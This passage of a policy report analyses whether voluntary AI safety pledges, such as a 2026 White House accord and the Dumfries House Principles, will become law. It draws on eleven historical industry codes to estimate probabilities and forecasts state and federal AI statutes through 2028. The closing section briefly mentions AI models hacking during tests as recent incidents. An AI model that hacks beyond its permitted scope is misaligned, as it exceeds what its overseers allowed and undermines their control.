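Much of the deadlock concerned federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and that July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Republican leaders then failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law to displace them. So he opposed only those AI statutes that would restrict developers. Many legislators wouldn't give up state laws without strong federal rules in return.

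Congress was already deadlocked before Zuckerberg drafted anything, so deadlock is a better explanation than the pledges for why it passed no law in the autumn of 2026. In Baron's model, firms self-regulate to bring about gridlock, but these companies already had it without making any pledges.

Trump and the companies may have acted anyway for reasons that had little to do with that Congress. Trump wanted an answer to public concern before the elections, and the companies wanted to keep him on their side and needed customers to trust them. "Safety is how trust is earned", Huang said at the White House. A Congress that can't agree on a law one year may also be able to the next, particularly after an election.

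The accord could therefore still forestall a law in 2027. The best sign would be legislators or officials citing the audits as a reason to wait, as the FTC cited the Online Privacy Alliance's guidelines in 1999. This evidence would be especially strong if a bill were advancing. But supporters of a law can also quote the accord, because the companies agreed in it that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps".

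The companies have their own reason to want a federal statute. A voluntary accord can't displace state law, so as long as Congress does nothing, frontier developers have to comply with the laws of California, New York, Illinois and any other state that joins them. Telemarketers had the same problem with state do-not-call lists.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December 2026 several developers signed another voluntary text, this time in Britain. Two months earlier, King Charles III had invited them and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations, then drafted the text's ten principles. According to LaCasse, the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

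They agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and protecting the environment. The king said the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". It isn't clear whether the principles have any legal force.

| | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
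|---|---|---|
| Main drafter | Meta's chief executive | Ditchley Foundation |
| Content | Four organisational steps | Ten general principles |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None reported |
| Later legislation | Mentioned as a possibility | None reported |

The Dumfries House Principles resemble the general AI principles of 2016 to 2019, which had little visible effect on statutes. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but can't easily check whether its model is honest by design, and a legislator would have to supply nearly all the detail to make that a legal requirement. Microsoft's reasons for staying out of the accord are not public. A promise to be prudent commits a company to very little, so its signature is weak evidence of what it will do or which laws it would accept.

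A foundation wrote the text, so any British law that later drew on it would be better evidence of the foundation's or the king's influence than of the industry's. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had called for international cooperation on governing AI a few days earlier, but neither he nor Parliament has linked a bill to the principles.

### Proposals for the new Congress

The next Congress opens in January 2027 with the Democrats in charge. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Companies have already begun making requests, several of which go well beyond the accord.

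According to Khan, OpenAI published its proposal on 2 June 2026, a day after Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders. The proposal mainly seeks to turn recent and pending state laws into a federal one. Because the state laws had made the companies' safety frameworks compulsory, an industry practice would enter federal law through the state laws. If Congress also displaced those laws, OpenAI would have a single national standard to follow.

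In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also wants a discussion of whether to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft would combine the government tests with companies' own evaluations and independent assessments, so its plan includes much of what the accord's signatories promised and adds the public authority that the accord lacks.

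In the same document, Microsoft asks governments to build on standards and practices already emerging in industry while keeping authority over the requirements. If Congress agreed, companies' current methods could become the starting point for the official tests. That would be a form of codification, and it could favour developers whose methods the government chose.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, writing on his own behalf, sent Congress an open letter with a seven-point framework. LaCasse reports that the framework would create a separate AI regulator to enforce rules on major developers, require safety disclosures, and include measures on human oversight, children's safety and cybersecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI had published new statements on regulation days earlier.

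Some members of Congress are asking the executive branch to act first. In November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton, whose task force oversees the accord, to call for faster deployment of AI tools that defend against cyberattacks and strong security standards for autonomous agents. Their letter shows that both senators found the government's existing measures inadequate two months after the accord.

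None of these proposals would simply write the accord's four steps into law, but they suggest that the accord hasn't led the industry's largest companies to oppose legislation. That fits poorly with the idea that companies use pledges to forestall laws, though a company that expects a law may ask for a mild one in the hope of avoiding something stricter. It should become easier to distinguish support for regulation from an attempt to limit it once bills include penalties and companies have to say whether they would accept those penalties without federal pre-emption in return.

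## Counting outcomes and forecasting the fate of AI principles

The proposals alone don't show whether the new Congress will write any AI pledges into law. Another estimate could come from how often earlier voluntary texts became law. Tech Monitor (2021) calls the shift from soft to hard law a "fairly well-known trajectory" for new technologies, but nobody seems to have published a dataset on how often it happens. The large databases count voluntary texts or bills without linking the two, and surveys that follow voluntary programmes over time mostly measure whether the programmes worked.

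### What the databases count

Arizona State University has a database of 634 AI soft-law programmes. They go back to 2001, but about 90% date from 2017 to 2019, according to *How soft law is used in AI governance*, written for Brookings by two of the database's creators. Only about 30% publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation. The researchers labelled each programme with up to 107 variables and themes, such as who created it and whether it discusses transparency. None of the variables they describe records what happened to a text after publication, and Gutierrez and Marchant call the database a "snapshot" in *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*.

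One could check which of the 634 programmes became law, but the resulting percentage would be hard to interpret. *Soft law 2.0* classes 54% of them as recommendations or strategies, which often contain nothing that a statute could adopt. The private sector acting alone also led only 23% of the American programmes and about 1% of the European ones. The researchers looked mainly for texts in English, as Gutierrez told Carnegie Council (2021), so they probably missed many from elsewhere.

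Other collections have the same gap. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards, and Tech Policy Press' *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* describes an analysis of 1,804 American bills on AI and automated decisions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes a voluntary code only if following it creates a formal presumption that a company is complying with a law already in force. That rule is sensible for mapping the law, but it leaves out codes that never gained such legal recognition.

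To measure how often codes become law, researchers need to start with the codes and trace what happens to them. AGORA, a collection of more than 600 AI laws, standards and similar documents, might eventually make this easier. beSpacific's *AI governance documents* reports that AGORA's compilers wanted to add major corporate commitments, which researchers could then compare with later statutes.

### Surveys of whether voluntary programmes worked

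In *Many Failures*, Gellman and Dixon (2011) reviewed eight American privacy efforts from 1997 to about 2007, including five run by industry. The NAI's decline was typical of these five. The Individual Reference Services Group lasted about four years and the Privacy Leadership Initiative about two. The BBBOnLine privacy seal stopped taking applications in 2007, and the Online Privacy Alliance did little after 2001.

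Gellman and Dixon count a programme's disappearance as a failure. That makes sense for judging whether anyone was protecting consumers, but an organisation's ideas can outlast it. California made posted privacy policies compulsory in 2003, two years after the Alliance's last substantive activity.

A programme can also influence the law by helping companies avoid new legislation. The principles of the Individual Reference Services Group probably did this, though they never became law themselves. Fourteen companies that sold information for identifying or locating people, including Equifax and LexisNexis, announced them in 1997. The FTC recommended letting the group show that its principles worked, although the principles gave people no way to see the public records that these companies kept about them. When the group disbanded in 2001, its lawyer said that a financial privacy law now regulated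 the information. Gellman and Dixon reply that the law didn't cover the group's members and was already almost two years old.

*Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), a report by the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, scored 161 voluntary schemes on how ambitious their targets were, whether they met them and how many firms took part. It found that 82% did poorly on at least one measure. Of the schemes that ran alongside other policies or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% scored at least medium on every measure the charity could assess, compared with 8% of the rest. For most schemes, the charity couldn't tell whether the scheme had caused any improvement.

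These scores don't help much in predicting which schemes will become law, because a scheme's failure can lead legislators to act. Germany's corporate governance code recommended that companies disclose what they paid each board member. Many companies didn't, so the legislature passed a law, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Private Rule-Making and Codes of Conduct* (2012).

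*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) draws on case studies of environmental technology, nanotechnology, information technology and the life sciences. Marchant told Carnegie Council that the case studies showed "a really mixed record". Gutierrez said that organisations followed soft law for one of three reasons: they expected a government to legislate if they didn't, they had written the rules themselves to avoid a law, or they gained something directly, such as a better reputation or protection from lawsuits.

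According to ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021), the case studies were part of a project funded by the Charles Koch Foundation on soft law as an alternative to regulation that can hinder innovation. This may help explain why the researchers concentrated on how to make soft law work. If firms follow a code to avoid a law, the code succeeds when no law passes, and counting statutes would miss that success.

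### Eleven texts from four histories

The histories of the early web, online advertising, file sharing and biotechnology include eleven texts that companies or trade bodies wrote, or mostly wrote, before a law covered the same conduct. The table leaves out the Asilomar recommendations because scientists wrote them, and section 512 because the parties negotiated it as a bill. It also leaves out the advertising industry's Do Not Track promise because the companies never agreed on what it required.

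| Text | Authors | Breadth | Precision | Threat of law | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens agreement, 1989 | Record companies, electronics makers | Both industries, but no songwriters | High | High | 1992 act required its copy-control system | 3 |
| Children's guidelines, 1997 | CARU | Wide in older media, narrow online | High | High | 1998 act adopted parental consent and added a safe harbour | 1.5 |
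| Online Privacy Alliance guidelines, 1998 | Companies, trade associations | Up to 80 organisations | Medium | High | California required posted policies in 2003 | 5 |
| SDMI specification, 1999 | Music, electronics and computer companies | Over 180 companies | High | Low | No law | – |
| NAI principles, 2000 | Advertising networks, with federal officials | Over 90% of the market | High | High | California adopted an opt-out in 2018, Virginia in 2021 | 18 |
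| P2P United code, 2003 | File-sharing companies | Six companies, but not Kazaa | Low | High | Supreme Court bypassed it in 2005 | 2 |
| User-generated content principles, 2007 | Media companies, video services | Nine companies, but not YouTube | High | Low | EU adopted a similar duty in 2019, with no documented link | 12 |
| DAA principles, 2009 | Advertising trade bodies | Wide | High | High | Virginia adopted a similar definition in 2021; California rejected the icon | 12 |
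| IASB code, 2009 | German DNA suppliers | Five companies | High | Medium | No law | – |
| IGSC protocol, 2009 | DNA suppliers | About 80% of capacity | High | Medium | Federal funding condition included similar steps in 2026 | 17 |
| Copyright Alert System, 2011 | Record companies, film studios, internet providers | Five of the largest providers | High | Medium | No law | – |

Broad membership doesn't seem to have been enough. More than 180 companies joined SDMI, and no law followed. The NAI covered most of its market at the start, but no state adopted its opt-out until 18 years later, after the original code had collapsed and been revived.

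The threat of a law is a better predictor of whether a text shaped later law. Of the six texts written under a high threat, five influenced a statute's wording or central mechanism. None of the other five texts clearly did. But anyone who rates the threat today knows how each case ended, and may rate it high because a law eventually passed. The pattern also can't show that the texts had much influence, since firms tend to write codes when a law is already likely.

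### Turning the table into a probability

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster starts with how often similar cases turned out a certain way, then adjusts that figure for what is different about the new case. This guards against the tendency to rely only on the details of the current dispute, which usually seem more decisive at the time than they later prove.

If *k* of *n* texts became law, the obvious estimate for the next text is *k*/*n*. That works badly with few cases. If none of three codes had become law, it would imply that no code ever could. A common correction is

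(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With no cases it gives 50%, and the imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate.

Statutes adopted the central device of four texts in the table: Athens, the children's guidelines, the Online Privacy Alliance's guidelines and the NAI's principles. The estimate is therefore (4 + 1) / (11 + 2) = 5/13, or 38%. Other definitions give quite different estimates.

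| What counts as becoming law | Texts that qualify | *k* of 11 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive wording, or the name of the industry's system | Athens, DAA | 2 | 23% |
| Central device | Athens, children's guidelines, Online Privacy Alliance, NAI | 4 | 38% |
| Central device, including doubtful cases | The same four, plus user-generated content and IGSC | 6 | 54% |
| Safe harbour for following an industry code | Children's guidelines | 1 | 15% |
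| Any of these, without the doubtful cases | The four with a central device, plus DAA | 5 | 46% |

The user-generated content principles are a doubtful case because they lack a link to the EU directive. The IGSC protocol is also doubtful, because a funding condition isn't a statute or regulation. California's 2022 law on university purchasing names the IGSC's criteria, but it is too narrow to remove that doubt.

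Safe harbours could become more common. Gary Marchant proposes that states let private AI standards serve as a shield against liability (article listed on the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology's *Gary E. Marchant — Articles*). He also notes a route that none of these definitions covers, in which courts may hold a company liable for harm that results from ignoring principles its industry has widely accepted (*Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Carnegie Council, 2021).

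Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate. Under the assumptions behind the formula, there is a 90% chance that the true rate for central devices is between about 18% and 61%. The formula also treats the cases as independent, but the two advertising codes came from overlapping groups, and the two DNA codes were nearly identical. Treating each pair as one case gives four out of nine, and an estimate of 45%.

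Only the Athens agreement and the children's guidelines led to a federal statute, so the estimate for a federal law is 3/13, or 23%. The state figure is higher partly because a text counts as a success if any one of the 50 state legislatures adopts it.

### Codes that people have forgotten

The table probably overstates how often voluntary texts become law, because a code that led to a statute is easier to find than one that didn't. Legislators cite it in hearings, agencies describe it in reports, and lawyers write about it. A code that firms quietly abandoned may survive only on an archived website. Gellman and Dixon acknowledge that some privacy programmes may have "disappeared without a trace", and that outsiders often can't assess what happened inside trade associations.

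Researchers also tend to return to the same examples. *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (Thierer, 2020) examines privacy policy, content oversight, domain names and cybersecurity, so half of its cases overlap with the history of the early web.

Gellman and Dixon's survey includes three industry programmes that aren't in the table: the Individual Reference Services Group, the Privacy Leadership Initiative and BBBOnLine. None of them seems to have become law. Adding them lowers the estimate for central devices from 38% to 5/16, or 31%. If every text in the table had one forgotten counterpart that never became law, the estimate would be 5/24, or 21%. Nobody knows how many forgotten codes there are, but the true figure is more likely below 38% than above it.

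### How long it takes

A forecast should also specify a time period. The five texts that influenced a statute took between a year and a half and 18 years to do so, with a median of five years. Only the children's guidelines became law within two years, which gives an estimate of 2/13, or 15%, for that period. Three texts became law within six years, which gives an estimate of 31%.

Principles can take a long time to reach law, so recent ones may turn out to be more successful than they look now. In 2017 the NAI's principles would have counted as a failure, but by 2021 two states had adopted their default. The DNA suppliers' protocol could soon count as a success too if Congress passes one of the bills on screening.

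A law can also take much longer than officials expect. Marchant recalled a meeting in about 2006 where US federal agencies said they would have to rely mainly on soft law for nanotechnology because regulations would take ten years. In 2021, about 15 years later, the United States still had no law specifically for nanotechnology.

### Forecasts for four kinds of AI promise

Predictions about AI governance have often been too vague to check. Gutierrez and Marchant predicted in 2021 that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance "for the foreseeable future", as quoted in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The EU has since passed its AI Act, and three American states have passed frontier AI laws, but whether the prediction was right depends on what "dominant" means and how long "the foreseeable future" is. Marchant was more specific when he told Carnegie Council that the United States was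 unlikely to get a single AI statute or agency, and so far it has neither at the federal level.

The promises in AI principle documents could meet different fates, so it makes sense to forecast them separately. The probabilities below only illustrate how to reason from the table, and another person could reasonably choose different numbers.

A starting estimate for Congress can be based on earlier texts when they were about as old as the Seoul commitments, which companies made in May 2024, about two and a half years ago. Ten of the eleven texts in the table had no federal statute at that age. One of those ten, the Athens agreement, got one within the next two years, which is about the time left until the end of 2028. The formula gives 2/12, or 17%.

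| Promise | What the law must require of developers of the most capable models | Another state by 31 December 2028 | Congress by 31 December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a framework for managing severe risks | 80% | 30% |
| Incident reports | Report serious incidents to a public body by a fixed deadline | 80% | 30% |
| Outside audit | Have an independent body check compliance at least every two years | 50% | 20% |
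| Halting | Withhold or withdraw a model if its risk exceeds a limit | 10% | 5% |

"Another state" means one that didn't already have the duty in early December 2026. This excludes California, New York and Illinois for disclosure and incident reports, only Illinois for audits, and no state for halting. A bill counts once it becomes law, even if it takes effect later or a court blocks it. Executive orders, funding conditions and voluntary accords don't count. A law that only makes companies follow their own frameworks doesn't count as a halting law, because a company could remove the promise to halt from its framework.

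The congressional figure for disclosure is above 17% because three states already require it and leading developers have supported these laws. It isn't much higher because President Trump could veto a bill and the deadlock over federal pre-emption may continue.

Incident reporting gets the same figures because all three state laws include it alongside disclosure, and a federal bill modelled on them would probably include both. There is also some evidence that voluntary reporting works poorly. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* cites a 2020 inspector general's report on a federal scheme for sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies joined, but few shared anything useful. CSIS suggests a possible alternative in aviation, where companies send reports to a research organisation that circulates them anonymously. If AI developers built a similar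 system that worked, legislators might feel less need for a mandate.

Audits are the hardest to forecast. New York and California dropped them from their bills, but California is reconsidering, and the six companies in the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026. If all six do so, a state could present an audit law as codifying existing practice, as California did with safety frameworks. If several miss the deadline, companies would find it easier to argue that audits aren't ready, but legislators might decide, as in Germany, that a voluntary promise isn't enough.

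The forecasts for halting are the lowest because the bans on releasing dangerous models in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both failed. The table is little help here, since few of its texts involved companies giving up sales. The closest match is DNA suppliers' practice of refusing suspicious orders, which no American statute yet requires for all customers.

Anyone could score these forecasts in January 2029. A common method is to count a law that passed as 1 and one that didn't as 0, subtract the forecast and square the result. If Congress requires disclosure, the 30% forecast scores (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. But eight forecasts are too few to show much about a forecaster's skill, particularly when a single federal bill could settle several of them at once. A federal law that displaced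 state laws could also stop more states from acting.

Revising the figures before then would be sensible. If no committee in either chamber has approved a frontier AI bill by the end of 2027, the figures for Congress should probably fall by about half.

### Why AI may differ from the earlier cases

California required safety frameworks two years after Anthropic published the first one. In the table, only the children's guidelines became law faster. Adding the frameworks as a twelfth case would raise the estimate for central devices from 38% to 43%. But adding them while leaving out the general AI principles of 2016 to 2019 would be selective. Counting those principles as one more failure would lower the estimate to 40%.

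Rapid technical progress can also make a promise obsolete before legislators adopt it or, as with the 1992 tape law, soon afterwards. AI companies have already rewritten their frameworks several times, so a law that copied one version in detail might soon impose rules that the companies had abandoned. This favours laws like California's, which require a framework without fixing most of its contents.

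There are also relatively few frontier developers, and most have already published frameworks. That makes it easier to negotiate a law they can accept than it was for the FTC to get thousands of websites to comply.

Recent incidents, such as AI models hacking during tests, probably make legislation more likely, but they may do less to raise the chance that a law follows the companies' own text. After a serious failure, legislators have less reason to trust the rules that were supposed to prevent it and more reason to consider measures the companies resisted. A major accident would therefore justify raising the forecast for halting by a larger proportion than the forecast for disclosure.
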